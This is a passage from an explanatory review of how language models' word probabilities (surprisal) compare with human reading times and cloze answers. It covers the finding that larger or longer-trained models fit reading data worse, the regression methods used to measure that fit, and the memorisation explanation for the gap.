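# How Language Models' Expectations Diverge from Human Expectations as the Models Predict Better

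## What is being compared when a model's expectations are set against a reader's?

A language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next in a text. Human readers also form expectations about the next word, and they read a word faster when they expected it. Psycholinguists, who study how people understand and produce language, have long used language models' probabilities as a stand-in for readers' expectations. For years, models that predicted text better also matched reading times better. From around 2022, studies of more powerful models found the opposite, as Oh and Linzen recount in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2026). This pattern, in which larger or longer-trained models fit human data worse, is called inverse scaling. It can occur because predicting the text and matching a reader's expectations are different goals.

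### What a language model computes

The oldest kind of language model, the n-gram model, counts sequences of n words and predicts each word from only the n − 1 words before it. *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* (Trott, Michaelov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "cream and sugar". The probability of "sugar" after "cream and" is the number of times "cream and sugar" occurs in a corpus (a large collection of text) divided by the number of times "cream and" occurs. This method works badly for phrases that are missing from the corpus. If "feed my iguana" never occurs, "iguana" gets a probability of about zero after "feed my", even if "feed my snake" is common.

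Neural language models generalize better. They represent each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar ways, and pass these lists through layers of adjustable weights, called parameters. In training, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the word that actually follows. Over billions of words, the model's probabilities come close to the statistics of its training text.

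These models predict tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words. A model might split "carpet" into "car" and "pet", for example. Researchers multiply the probabilities of the pieces to get the probability of the word. In *Clozing the Gap*, Nair and Oh (2026) point out that this method can never give "carpet" a higher probability than "car", even in a sentence about living-room floors, because "carpet" starts with "car". They avoid the problem by including the probability of the space that ends the word.

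Researchers usually describe a model by its size, which is its number of parameters, and by the number of tokens of text it trained on. *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (Oh and Schuler, 2022) compares seventeen models, from the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, with about 124 million parameters, to a version of Meta's OPT with 66 billion. GPT-2 trained on an estimated 15 billion tokens and OPT on about 180 billion. Llama 3, a later Meta model, trained on as many as 15 trillion words, according to Oh and Linzen, whereas a typical English-speaking child has experienced at most 100 million words by age 12.

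Most comparisons with readers use surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives a word in its context:

surprisal(word) = −log₂ P(word | preceding words)

A word that was certain to come has a surprisal of 0 bits. A word with probability 1/2 has 1 bit, and every further halving of the probability adds another. The average surprisal over a text shows how badly a model predicts it, and researchers usually report this as perplexity:

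perplexity = 2^(average surprisal)

A stronger predictor is a model that gives higher average probability to the words that actually occur, whether because of its size, training data or design. Perplexity measures this, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 30 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely words. Wilcox, Gauthier and colleagues (2020), in *On the Predictive Power of Neural Language Models*, caution that perplexities are comparable only between models with the same vocabulary.

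### How researchers measure what readers expect

The probability a reader assigns to a word cannot be measured directly. The closest substitute comes from the cloze task, in which people see the start of a sentence and supply the next word. The share of people who give a particular word is its cloze probability. One experiment that Nair and Oh reanalyse has 216 triplets of sentences, each built around one target word. In the triplet for "glasses", the high-cloze sentence begins "Her vision is terrible and she has to wear", the moderate one "She looks very different when she has to wear", and the low one "Her mother was adamant that she has to wear". Across all the triplets, people supplied the target word about 91% of the time for high-cloze sentences, 20% for moderate ones and 1% for low ones.

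The cloze task measures the probabilities of unlikely words poorly. The datasets in that study have some 40 to 90 responses per context, so most words that could follow get no responses, which would give them a probability of zero and infinite surprisal. Nair and Oh therefore add one to each word's count and a constant to the total, and a constant of 200 worked best. With 40 responses, every word that nobody produced then gets a probability of 1/240, or a surprisal of 7.9 bits, whether it is slightly unusual or absurd. According to Oh and Linzen, reliably telling two improbable words apart would take many millions of participants. The task also may not capture what people do when reading at speed, because participants stop to think of one answer.

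Models' probabilities agree only moderately with people's cloze answers. In *surprisal is Not a Theory*, Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026) compared three small models with cloze answers to 3,085 sentences. For example, the most common answers to "He hated bees and feared encountering a" were "hive", "swarm", "bee" and "nest". The highest rank correlation between a model's probabilities and the human ones was 0.45. Agreement was weaker for improbable words, perhaps partly because so few people produce them.

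Reading times, the other main source of evidence, measure effort, and researchers have to infer expectations from it. In self-paced reading, each key press reveals the next word, and the reading time is the interval between presses. In eye-tracking, a camera records where the eyes rest and for how long. First-pass time, also called gaze duration, runs from the moment the eyes enter a word from the left until they leave it in either direction. Go-past time runs until they leave it to the right, so it includes any time spent rereading earlier words. *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* (Kiegeland, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2026) defines total time as the total duration of all fixations on the word, including later returns.

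Suppose a reader looks at "glasses" for 220 milliseconds, jumps back to "wear" for 180, returns to "glasses" for 150 and moves on. The first-pass time for "glasses" is 220 milliseconds, the go-past time is 550 and the total time is 370. When a word makes readers go back to check something, its first-pass time may barely reflect this.

The N400 is a negative swing in the brain's electrical response, measured by electrodes on the scalp, that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears. According to *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Contextual Probability and N400 Amplitude*, the response is large by default and shrinks when the context has already activated the brain's representation of the word. Words with higher cloze probability produce a smaller N400, and *Strong Prediction* cites earlier work that found correlations between the two with a magnitude of 0.9 or more.

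### Surprisal theory

Surprisal theory links a word's probability to its reading time by proposing that the effort of processing a word is proportional to its surprisal. Hale (2001) proposed the theory in *A Probabilistic Earley Parser as a Psycholinguistic Model*, using a grammar whose rules carry probabilities. One test case was "The horse raced past the barn fell", a garden-path sentence, which is one whose opening suggests one structure and whose later words force another. Readers take "raced" as the main verb until "fell" shows that somebody raced the horse past the barn. In Hale's small grammar, every word before "fell" has a surprisal of at most 1 bit, but "fell" has a surprisal of 5.9 bits because it rules out the structure that held most of the probability.

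Levy (2007), in *Expectation-based syntactic comprehension*, gave a reason why effort should follow the logarithm. Suppose a reader holds a probability distribution over all the structures that the sentence might turn out to have. A new word eliminates some of them. The survivors keep their proportions to one another, and each grows by the same factor, 1/P(word), so that the probabilities again add up to 1. Levy measured the size of this update by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another:

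D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) × log₂ [p(x) / q(x)]

The divergence compares p, the distribution after the word, with q, the distribution before it. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. For every structure the word does not rule out, p(x)/q(x) equals 1/P(word), so the sum is −log₂ P(word), which is the surprisal.

Levy concluded from this that a reader's mental grammar affects difficulty only through the word probabilities it yields. Any two systems with the same word probabilities therefore predict the same difficulty, however they work internally. This made it acceptable to replace grammars with any program that gave good probabilities, and most researchers now use neural models. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues object that different models arrive at their probabilities in different ways, and that researchers should stop treating those probabilities as interchangeable.

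The logarithmic relationship between a word's probability and its reading time has good support. In *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time*, Shain, Meister and colleagues (2024) analysed six English reading datasets with over 2.2 million data points and found that reading time rose roughly in a straight line with surprisal. A drop in probability from 0.001 to 0.0001 therefore adds about as much reading time as a drop from 0.1 to 0.01. They do not claim that surprisal is the only source of difficulty.

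### How the fit is computed

Long words and rare words take longer to read in any context, and they also tend to have high surprisal. A plain correlation between surprisal and reading time would mix these effects up. Researchers therefore fit two regressions, a baseline without surprisal and a full version with it:

baseline: reading time = b₀ + b₁ × length + b₂ × log frequency + error

full: reading time = b₀ + b₁ × length + b₂ × log frequency + b₃ × surprisal + error

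*A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026), a study of Chinese reading, uses regressions of this form. It adds the same terms for the preceding word, because difficulty at one word often spills over to the next. It also allows for differences between readers.

Each regression gives a predicted time for every word and a spread of likely errors around it. The log-likelihood of an observed time is the logarithm of the probability density that the regression assigns to it. The fit of a language model to reading times is the gain from adding its surprisal:

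ΔLL = log-likelihood of the full regression − log-likelihood of the baseline

In an invented example, the baseline predicts 300 milliseconds for a word and the full regression predicts 340, while the reader takes 350. If both regressions have a standard deviation of 100, the gain on that word is (50² − 10²) / (2 × 100²), or 0.12 in natural-log units. Real averages are much smaller. Kiegeland and colleagues plot theirs in thousandths of a unit per observation. Reading times are noisy, so ΔLL is better for ranking language models than for showing how much of reading any of them explains.

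The size of the gain depends on the procedure. Wilcox and colleagues compute it on data held out from the fitting, so that fitting noise does not inflate it, and they include word frequency in the baseline. Oh and Schuler's baseline includes word length, position in the sentence and some eye-movement variables but not word frequency, so part of the gain from surprisal can come from how common a word is. Kiegeland and colleagues add that ΔLL values are not comparable between analyses that divide the text into different units, because each division produces a different regression problem.

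### Why a better predictor can be a worse model of a reader

Training lowers a model's cross-entropy, which is its expected surprisal when the words come from the text's own distribution. Let p stand for the probabilities with which words actually follow a given context in the text, and q for the model's probabilities. Then

cross-entropy(p, q) = entropy(p) + D(p ‖ q)

The entropy of the text is the uncertainty that remains because more than one word can follow. No model can get below it, so *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) treats it as an irreducible floor. Training can reduce only the model's divergence from the text, and the equation has no term for the reader.

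This is easy to overlook because people wrote the text. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023), which sets out the same identity, even describes p as the humans' distribution. But p describes what humans write. Someone who writes "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", an example from Oh and Linzen, usually knows how the sentence ends, but a reader may not.

The following numbers are invented to show the effect when only three words can come next. Model A assigns them equal probability, model B has learned a little, and model C has learned the text's distribution exactly.

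| | Tupelo | Memphis | Nashville | Cross-entropy on the text (bits) | Divergence from readers (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 | | |
| Readers | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | | |
| Model A | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.585 | 0.063 |
| Model B | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 1.212 | 0.009 |
| Model C | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.557 | 1.085 |

For model B, the cross-entropy is 0.9 × 1.152 + 0.07 × 1.515 + 0.03 × 2.322, with each surprisal weighted by how often that word occurs in the text. The last column applies the divergence formula with the readers' probabilities as p and the model's as q. Cross-entropy falls at every step and reaches its lowest possible value, 0.557 bits, with model C. The divergence from readers first shrinks and then grows to more than a hundred times its lowest value. Model C matches the text's word probabilities exactly, yet it diverges more from the readers than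 a model that has learned nothing.

Divergence and ΔLL measure different things, however. A regression can stretch and shift surprisal values freely, so ΔLL depends on whether a model's surprisal rises and falls with the readers' own. Model A has low divergence, but it gives all three words the same surprisal and so could not explain any difference in their reading times. Counting the three words equally, the correlation with the readers' surprisal is 0.95 for model B and 0.69 for model C. The match still rises and then falls, though model A now comes last. Model C's mismatch is mainly over Memphis, which the readers find exactly as likely as Tupelo. Model C gives Memphis 3.7 bits more surprisal than Tupelo, and stretching or shifting the values cannot correct that.

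The arithmetic allows such a reversal but does not require it. Between A and B, the model's predictions get closer to both the text and the readers' expectations. If readers' expectations matched the text exactly, the predictions would keep getting closer to both as the model improved. Experiments are needed to determine whether real models have passed the point where their predictions are closest to readers' expectations.

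Cotterell (2026), in *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)*, argues that surprisal theory cannot fail if any language model may stand in for the reader's internal probabilities, which nobody can observe. For any pattern of difficulty d, one can build a model that gives each word a probability proportional to e^(−d), and its surprisal will reproduce the pattern up to a constant for each context. Cotterell argues that the field escaped this problem by assuming, largely without saying so, that the right model is the distribution behind the corpus. This assumption made the theory testable, because it implies that this distribution should predict difficulty best. But among the strongest language models, those that predict text better fit reading difficulty worse, which counts against the assumption.

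Cotterell concedes that the case has gaps. It assumes that the largest models have come close to the distribution of the text, which is plausible but unproven. A corpus of conversation might also match readers' expectations better than web text does. And if people use one internal model for both producing and understanding language, the text would reflect readers' expectations, though imperfectly. That seems unlikely to help with a sentence about Elvis's birthplace, since the writer knows something that many readers do not. It is more believable for ordinary grammar and common phrases, where a model that moves closer to the text may well move closer to the reader too.

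## When does better prediction stop improving the fit to reading times?

In English, the fit to reading times usually peaks early in training, after a model has processed about two billion tokens. Most studies before 2022 used models trained on far less text than that, and later studies used models trained on far more, which can explain why the earlier and later studies reached opposite conclusions. The evidence for a peak is weaker in other languages, and where the peak falls depends on the texts, the readers and the measure of reading time.

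### The early trend and its first exception

Goodkind and Bicknell (2018) compared n-gram models with LSTMs, neural networks that process a text word by word and keep a running summary of it. Fit to reading times improved linearly as perplexity fell.

Two years later, Wilcox and colleagues repeated the test with more than two dozen models. These included 5-gram models, LSTMs, networks that also learn sentence structure from annotated examples, and Transformers, the design behind GPT-2 and most later language models. The training sets ranged from 40,000 sentences to about 2 million (42 million tokens). In all three English reading datasets, models with lower perplexity fitted reading times better. The effect was statistically significant for three of the four training sets (p < 0.01) and not quite significant for the largest (p = 0.07). According to *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic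 Reading Time Best* (2026), studies of this period found the same pattern whether the stronger models had more parameters, a more advanced design or more training text.

Even then, perplexity did not fully determine fit. On one eye-tracking dataset, some n-gram models fitted reading times better than neural models with half the perplexity. Wilcox and colleagues also scored each model on 34 tests of English grammar. After accounting for perplexity, they found that these scores did not help explain fit.

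The first clear exception came from Japanese. In *Lower Perplexity is Not Always Human-Like*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2021) trained 111 English models and 111 Japanese models, varying the design, the amount of text and the number of training updates, and compared the models' surprisal with gaze durations. In English, lower perplexity almost always went with better fit (the rank correlation was −0.87). In Japanese, the correlation was −0.68 among models with a perplexity above 400, but +0.53 among models below 400, where the better predictors tended to fit reading times worse. The best-fitting Japanese model was an LSTM trained on a tenth of the available text for only 1,000 updates, while others received up to 100,000.

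Kuribayashi and colleagues proposed an explanation specific to Japanese. Readers' effort varies a good deal within a Japanese sentence, and they argued that continued training evens out the surprisal that should vary with it. However, the Japanese data had only 6,009 data points, compared with 214,955 in English. The Japanese reading times were also recorded for whole phrases, which averaged 3.4 tokens, while the English words averaged 1.3. Oh and Schuler later suggested that these larger units might account for the odd result. An explanation specific to Japanese now seems less necessary, because the same rise and fall in fit appears in English once the models are strong enough.

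### The reversal in seventeen English models

Oh, Clark, and Schuler (2022) found the English reversal in a follow-up analysis of the four sizes of GPT-2, where each larger model fitted reading times worse than the one before. In a study of six English datasets, Shain and colleagues found that the smallest GPT-2 fitted substantially better than GPT-3. De Varda and Marelli (2023) note in *Scaling in Cognitive Modelling* that GPT-3 was about a thousand times larger and had lower perplexity.

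Oh and Schuler then tested the pattern on seventeen models from three families. The models within each family differ mainly in size.

| Family | Models | Parameters | Training tokens (estimated) | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4 | 124 million to 1.6 billion | 15 billion | 124 million |
| GPT-Neo | 5 | 125 million to 20 billion | 247 billion | 125 million |
| OPT | 8 | 125 million to 66 billion | 180 billion | 125 million |

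Oh and Schuler used reading times from two datasets. For the Natural Stories corpus, 181 people read ten English stories by self-paced reading. For the Dundee corpus, ten people read 67 newspaper editorials while an eye-tracker recorded their gaze, from which Oh and Schuler took the go-past times. They excluded words at the edges of sentences, words that a reader never looked at, and key presses faster than 100 milliseconds or slower than 3,000. This left 770,102 reading times in Natural Stories and 195,507 in Dundee, and they used about half of each for the comparison. For each of the seventeen models, they fitted a regression that added the model's surprisal to the same baseline. Every regression had the same number of terms, so no model had an advantage from extra flexibility.

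Within each model family, fit fell with every increase in size on both datasets. The decline was roughly linear in the logarithm of perplexity. The slope was statistically significant in five of the six combinations of family and dataset, but not for GPT-2 on Natural Stories (p = 0.07), where the line was fitted to only four models. The larger models' largest errors were on names, other nouns and adjectives, which people read more slowly than the models' low surprisal implied.

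The pattern is less consistent across model families. OPT models generally had lower perplexity than GPT-2 models of similar size, yet they fitted reading times better. Oh and Schuler attributed this to OPT's larger training set, but the GPT-Neo models were trained on still more text and did no better than OPT. The reversal therefore applies to models that share their training data, and perplexity alone is not enough to tell which of any two models will fit reading times better.

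The word intercepts in Oh and Schuler's regressions could have distorted the result. Each word had its own intercept, a constant that allows it to be read slowly or quickly in general, whatever its context. In the Dundee data, the regressions for larger models had lower log-likelihoods than those for smaller models, but about the same average squared errors. This was because the intercepts varied more in the regressions for larger models, which compensated for errors in surprisal, but the fitting procedure penalises such variation. When Oh and Schuler refitted all seventeen regressions without these intercepts, the squared errors generally rose with model size, so the decline in fit does not depend on the intercepts.

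Their baseline also left out word frequency. In the earlier analysis of GPT-2, however, the order of the four models stayed the same when Oh, Clark and Schuler added frequency to the baseline. The order also stayed the same under a regression method that models how the effect of one word spills over to later ones.

### The peak at about two billion training tokens

The seventeen models had all finished training, so comparing them could not show when in training the decline began. *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (Oh and Schuler, 2023) addresses this question with Pythia, a family of eight English models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. All eight trained on the same text in the same order, and their developers released checkpoints, copies of each model saved during training. Each training step covers about 2.1 million tokens, and the full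 run of 143,000 steps covers about 300 billion. Oh and Schuler computed surprisal at every public checkpoint and measured how well it fit the reading times in Natural Stories and Dundee.

Most of the models fitted reading times best after 1,000 training steps, or about two billion tokens. The neighbouring checkpoints are at 512 and 2,000 steps, so the true peak could lie anywhere from about one to four billion tokens. At the peak, fit was not systematically related to model size. By the end of training, each larger model fitted worse than the next smaller one. The gap between large and small models therefore develops during the 99% of training after the peak, and is not due to size alone.

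Two billion tokens is still well over ten times as much language as a typical child has experienced by age 12, so the peak does not mark the point where a model has seen as much language as a person. Oh and Schuler suggest that models first learn things that readers also know, such as which nouns usually go with which verbs, and that later training adds predictions that readers could not make.

In a second experiment, Oh and Schuler tested whether a model can be too small for its fit to reading times to peak and then decline. They trained eight more models, the largest of which was the size of the smallest Pythia model, for 10,000 steps, or about 21 billion tokens. The fit of the two largest again peaked at 1,000 steps. For some of the smaller ones, it peaked at around 2,000 steps and then levelled off without declining. At the end of training, the best fit came from a model with two layers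 that represented each word by 192 numbers. Larger models predicted the text better but fitted reading times worse, and smaller ones did worse at both. Small models seem to lack the capacity to learn the predictions that make larger models fit reading times worse.

The exact position of the peak depends on the analysis. These regressions left out word frequency and the effects of preceding words, and Oh and Schuler acknowledge that adding frequency might move the peak.

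### How the two trends join

When Oh and Schuler plotted fit against the logarithm of perplexity, checkpoints from Pythia models of all sizes fell along one curve. A small model late in training and a large model early in training had similar fit if they predicted the text equally well.

Oh and Linzen redrew this analysis to connect the older and newer studies. They plotted the improvement in fit against the average log probability that each model gives to the correct next word. On both datasets, fit rises as prediction improves, peaks and then falls. The plot uses the same model family and reading times as the checkpoint study, so it is not independent confirmation. It does show that the older and newer findings can both be right, because the studies covered different parts of the curve.

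The amounts of training text are consistent with this account. The largest training set in Wilcox and colleagues' study had about one-fiftieth as many tokens as Pythia had seen when its fit to reading times peaked. GPT-2 trained on about seven times as many tokens as Pythia had seen at that peak, and OPT on almost ninety times as many. When Oh and Schuler put surprisal from Wilcox and colleagues' models into their own regressions, it generally fitted reading times worse than surprisal from the seventeen newer models, as one would expect if the older models had stopped training well short of the peak.

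However, a single curve is too simple to describe all models. OPT has lower perplexity than GPT-2 and both families are past the peak, so on a single curve OPT should have fit reading times worse, but it fit them better. Training data evidently affects the height of the curve as well as how far along it a model gets.

### Other languages and other measures

De Varda and Marelli looked for inverse scaling in ten languages from four language families. Their eye-tracking data came from people reading twelve short encyclopedia-style texts in their native language, with about 65,000 data points per language on average. Surprisal came from four sizes of XGLM, a multilingual model, with 564 million to 4.5 billion parameters. The result depended on the measure:

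| Measure | What it covers | Best-fitting model |
|---|---|---|
| First fixation | The first time the eyes rest on the word | 564 million |
| Gaze duration | All fixations before the eyes first leave the word | 564 million, narrowly ahead of 1.7 billion |
| Total reading time | All fixations, including later returns | 1.7 billion |

De Varda and Marelli think that early measures reflect the recognition of a word and late ones its integration into the sentence, and that the second process, being more complex, may need a larger model to predict it. The evidence for this is slim. The 1.7-billion model, which did best on total reading time, is only the second smallest of the four. Go-past times also include rereading, yet they showed the full reversal in the English Dundee data. The safer conclusion is that the best size depends on the measure, and that neither of the two largest XGLM models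 came first on any of the three. De Varda and Marelli also standardised the gains within each language, so their averages show which size did best but not by how much.

*Probing for Reading Times* (2026) gives another reason not to treat all reading-time measures alike. Across five languages, surprisal better predicted total reading time, while the activations in a model's early layers better predicted first fixation and gaze durations. The best predictor also varied by language.

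*Language models emulate certain cognitive profiles* (Haller, Bolliger and Jaeger, 2024) tested somewhat newer models on German. It used existing reading data from 61 native speakers and computed surprisal with German versions of two GPT-2 models, two Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and Mixtral, a larger model from the French company Mistral. The smaller GPT-2 fitted gaze durations best, and fit fell as size increased. The study included word frequency in its baseline and measured fit on held-out data, which avoids two weaknesses of the early English work. But the five models come from three families with different training data, so the decline can't be attributed to size alone.

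The corpus also includes the readers' scores on thirteen psychological tests. Haller and colleagues found that all five models fit the reading times of people with low verbal intelligence scores better than those of people with high scores. The point at which a model fits best may therefore depend on whose reading times researchers use, and a single curve for all readers would not show this.

Boeve and Bogaerts (2025) compared Dutch models of various sizes. According to *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, those models also differed in their training data and had no public checkpoints, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of size from other factors. The same paper found that in Mandarin the direction of the trend depends on the corpus. Several results outside English suggest inverse scaling, but few experiments isolate its cause.

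### How large is the decline?

A ranking of models can rest on small differences. Nusbaumer, de-Dios-Flores and colleagues (2026), in *STRUCTURALCOST*, collected self-paced reading times from 475 people, who read short English sentences written for the experiment. The correlation between surprisal and average reading time was between 0.51 and 0.53 for every model they tested, whatever its size or design. They attribute this to word length and frequency, which account for a large share of reading time and which any reasonable model will track.

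Regressions that control for word length and frequency show a larger difference. The table gives the total gain in log-likelihood from adding each model's surprisal, calculated as half the chi-squared values that Nusbaumer and colleagues report. Mamba is a family of models that compress the preceding text into a fixed-size summary.

| Family | Smallest model tested | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
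| GPT-2 (124 million, 774 million, 1.5 billion) | 541 | 629 | 505 |
| Pythia (70 million, 1.4 billion, 12 billion) | 465 | 583 | 503 |
| Mamba (130 million, 1.4 billion, 2.8 billion) | 523 | 450 | 423 |

Within each family, the worst size gains about 20% less than the best, a real but moderate difference. Two simple n-gram models gained 470 and 497, more than the two larger Mamba models. The gains also don't fall with every increase in size, as they do in Natural Stories and Dundee, since the middle size does best for GPT-2 and Pythia. The materials may be part of the reason, because the sentences had only 13 to 15 words each and appeared without a surrounding story, which gave a large model little context to use.

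Natural texts can also produce a different order. Kajikawa, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *Using LMs to Model the Effects of Context and Coreference*, tested the four GPT-2 sizes on OneStop, a recent eye-tracking dataset of 180 people reading news articles. GPT-2 Medium, with 355 million parameters, consistently fitted reading times better than GPT-2 Small, with 124 million. They note that this departs from the consensus that GPT-2 Small is the best predictor of English reading times. Unlike Oh and Schuler, they averaged reading times across people, included frequency and the effects of preceding words in the baseline, and measured fit on held-out text. Any of these differences might contribute, as might the articles themselves. Both models are small by current standards, so the result casts more doubt on where the fit peaks than on whether it peaks.

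No single model is therefore the right choice for every dataset when a researcher needs surprisal as a control variable. Oh and Schuler advise against assuming that the largest available model is best, and they recommend including surprisal from smaller ones.

### The models tested so far

All of this evidence comes from models far weaker than today's leading ones. The most capable models in these comparisons are GPT-3, Llama 2 and Mixtral, and the most carefully controlled experiments use older or smaller ones. The studies from 2026 still use such models. *The Depth of a Prediction* (Riccio and Maturo, 2026) uses ten GPT-2, OPT and Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. Nusbaumer and colleagues use models of up to 12 billion. Kajikawa and colleagues rely mainly on GPT-2, with checks on GPT-Neo and OPT models of up to 66 billion parameters.

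Leading models are hard to use in these studies for practical reasons. Calculating surprisal requires the probability of each word that actually appears in the text, which companies generally do not provide for these models. Scaling experiments also need models of several sizes trained on the same data, preferably with checkpoints, and few model families offer that. Finally, leading models are trained further to follow instructions and solve problems. Their probabilities no longer serve only to predict text, so testing them would change more than the quality of prediction.

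Oh and Schuler expected language models to keep getting worse at predicting reading times as they grew. This is an extrapolation, and their own results suggest it has a limit. Within each model family, fit fell roughly linearly as average surprisal (the logarithm of perplexity) fell. Average surprisal cannot fall below the entropy of the text, so if the linear trend continued, the decline in fit would slow as models approached that minimum and then stop. Nobody knows how close the minimum is, so it is an open question how well such a model's surprisal would still predict reading times.

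## Do models know things that readers do not?

Language models predict text much better than people do, and they retain far more facts than any reader. Oh and Linzen argue that this is a main reason why models that predict better fit reading times worse, because they give high probability to words that readers do not expect. The difference in predictive ability is well supported, but its link to reading times is less certain because most reading experiments did not measure what their readers knew.

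### Guessing contests

*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) compared people and models directly. Sixty people played an online game in which each player worked through a random stretch of web text, guessing the next token and seeing the correct one before guessing the one after it. The players were staff and advisers of the researchers' laboratory and members of a Facebook group, and they earned $30 an hour. They made 18,530 guesses in total.

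The players guessed correctly 29% of the time. On the same texts, GPT-3 was right 56% of the time, and even the smallest GPT-Neo, with 125 million parameters, beat every player. Practice helped little. The seven players who made more than 500 guesses each scored between 26% and 32%. They took about five hours each, or roughly half a minute per guess, which is far longer than a reader spends on a word, so time pressure does not explain the result. The gap was smaller in an experiment by Goldstein and colleagues (2022), which used a podcast transcript. According to Shlegeris and colleagues, a group of 50 people was right 28% of the time in that experiment, and GPT-2 was right 36% of the time.

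The game put people at some disadvantage because they had not studied how the models' vocabulary splits words into pieces. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, 62% of the total, the gap narrowed considerably. This may be because the filter removed unfamiliar word pieces. But it also removed many rare names, which often consist of several tokens, and a model's wide knowledge would help it most on those.

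Accuracy depends only on the top guess, so a second game estimated people's perplexity. Because nobody can state a probability for each of some 50,000 tokens, 54 people instead saw the start of a text with two possible next tokens and judged how likely each was to be the real one. A probability can be calculated from such comparisons. Suppose there are only three possible tokens, and a person judges the correct one to be twice as likely as the second and four times as likely as the third. Its probability is then 1 / (1 + 1/2 + 1/4), or 0.57. Comparing the correct token with all 50,000 alternatives would take far too many questions, so the researchers sampled a few alternatives from the smallest GPT-2 and weighted the answers to correct for how they had chosen them.

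By this estimate, people did worse than even a two-layer toy model, but the estimate is weaker evidence than the accuracy game. It assumes that all players share the same probabilities and can state them accurately under a complicated scoring rule. Buck, Fabien and Lawrence, three of the same researchers, concede in an earlier post about the games, *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, that people's high perplexity is probably due in part to their difficulty in stating probabilities. The estimate also conflicts with Claude Shannon's classic 1950 estimate, which corresponds to a perplexity between 7 and 60 per token.

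Neither game shows why the models win. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) suggests that they may win because they have more general knowledge. Buck and colleagues point out that much of the task is guessing an author's sentence structure and word choice. A model can improve a lot at this without knowing anything more about the world.

### Comparing models with cloze answers

Cloze answers show which words people expect and how often they are right. Oh and Linzen give an example from the Provo corpus, a collection of short English passages with cloze answers for every word. The next word in the passage is "Carrington", an astronomer's name, and Llama 3 gives high probabilities to the names of several astronomers, including Carrington. Oh and Linzen compare the model's top five words with the five most common answers from 41 people to illustrate how much more factual knowledge the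 model has than an average person. The example was chosen to make this point, so it does not show how common such cases are.

Broader comparisons give different results. Jacobs and Grobol (2026), in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, compared probabilities from seven sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, with people's answers to the same 3,085 sentence openings that Buxó-Lugo and colleagues used. Each opening had at least 100 answers. Larger models generally ranked these answers in a more humanlike order. The largest model did best, and its rank correlation with cloze probability was about 0.48.

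Even this model gave people's answers too little probability. Words that three in four people supplied had an average probability of only about 0.25 in the model. This is partly because the model also gave probability to words that nobody supplied. But when Jacobs and Grobol divided the model's probability among the human answers alone, the model still mostly gave the common answers too little.

This finding and the finding that models are more certain than people can both be true, because they concern different words. The sentences here, which psycholinguists wrote for experiments, call for everyday knowledge about things like bees and have no single correct ending. In natural text, the relevant probability is that of the word the author wrote, which may depend on a fact. Cloze probabilities can also exaggerate people's confidence. If everyone thought a word had a 30% chance of coming next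 and every other word was less likely, everyone might supply that word, and its cloze probability would be 1. Jacobs and Grobol acknowledge that people may not choose words in proportion to how strongly the words come to mind.

*Large-scale cloze evaluation* (Jacobs, Grobol and Tsang, 2024) found similar problems with GPT-2, the smaller Pythia models and RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words. The 160-million-parameter Pythia model ranked people's most common answer first only 28% of the time and tended to rank their rare answers too high. Its agreement with people's ranking improved until about 50,000 training steps, or roughly 100 billion tokens, and then levelled off. Most Pythia models fit reading times best after only 1,000 steps.

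Much of the training that makes models fit reading times worse also makes them fit cloze answers better. At least some of what models learn in that period must therefore be knowledge that people also have or can work out, though readers may not use all of it at each word. Jacobs and Grobol suggest that people rely more on meaning and distant context in the cloze task than in reading.

However, larger models' answers are only slightly closer to people's in meaning. For each word, Jacobs and Grobol listed the 20 words closest to it in meaning, once among the people's answers and once among each model's. The two lists overlapped by 48.7% for the model with 70 million parameters and by 49.8% for the one with 2.8 billion. With shorter lists, larger models had no significant advantage.

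Cloze data are also too coarse to settle how readers' expectations differ from a model's. Nair and Oh found that GPT-2's surprisal predicted reading times better than cloze answers did on four of six measures. This advantage disappeared when they estimated GPT-2's probabilities as in a cloze study, by drawing only as many words from it as there were human answers and counting them. GPT-2's better fit therefore does not show that it captures readers' expectations better than a large enough set of human answers could.

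### Which words larger models get wrong

The memorization explanation is that models retain much of their training text, including facts that readers may not know. A larger training set contains more facts, especially when it includes sources such as Wikipedia. Oh and Linzen cite studies in which models memorized some examples after seeing them only a few times. Oh and Schuler cite a study in which larger versions of GPT-Neo reproduced more of their training text word for word. When a model has retained the relevant fact, it assigns the next word low surprisal. A reader who doesn't know the fact finds the word unexpected and slows down, so a regression based on the model's surprisal predicts too short a reading time.

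Oh and Schuler looked for this pattern in the errors of their regressions for the seventeen GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT models. They labelled every word by its part of speech, its place in the sentence's structure, and whether it belonged to a name. They then searched for the group of words on which errors grew fastest as the models' perplexity fell, considering only groups that made up more than 1% of the data. After finding one, they set it aside and searched the rest.

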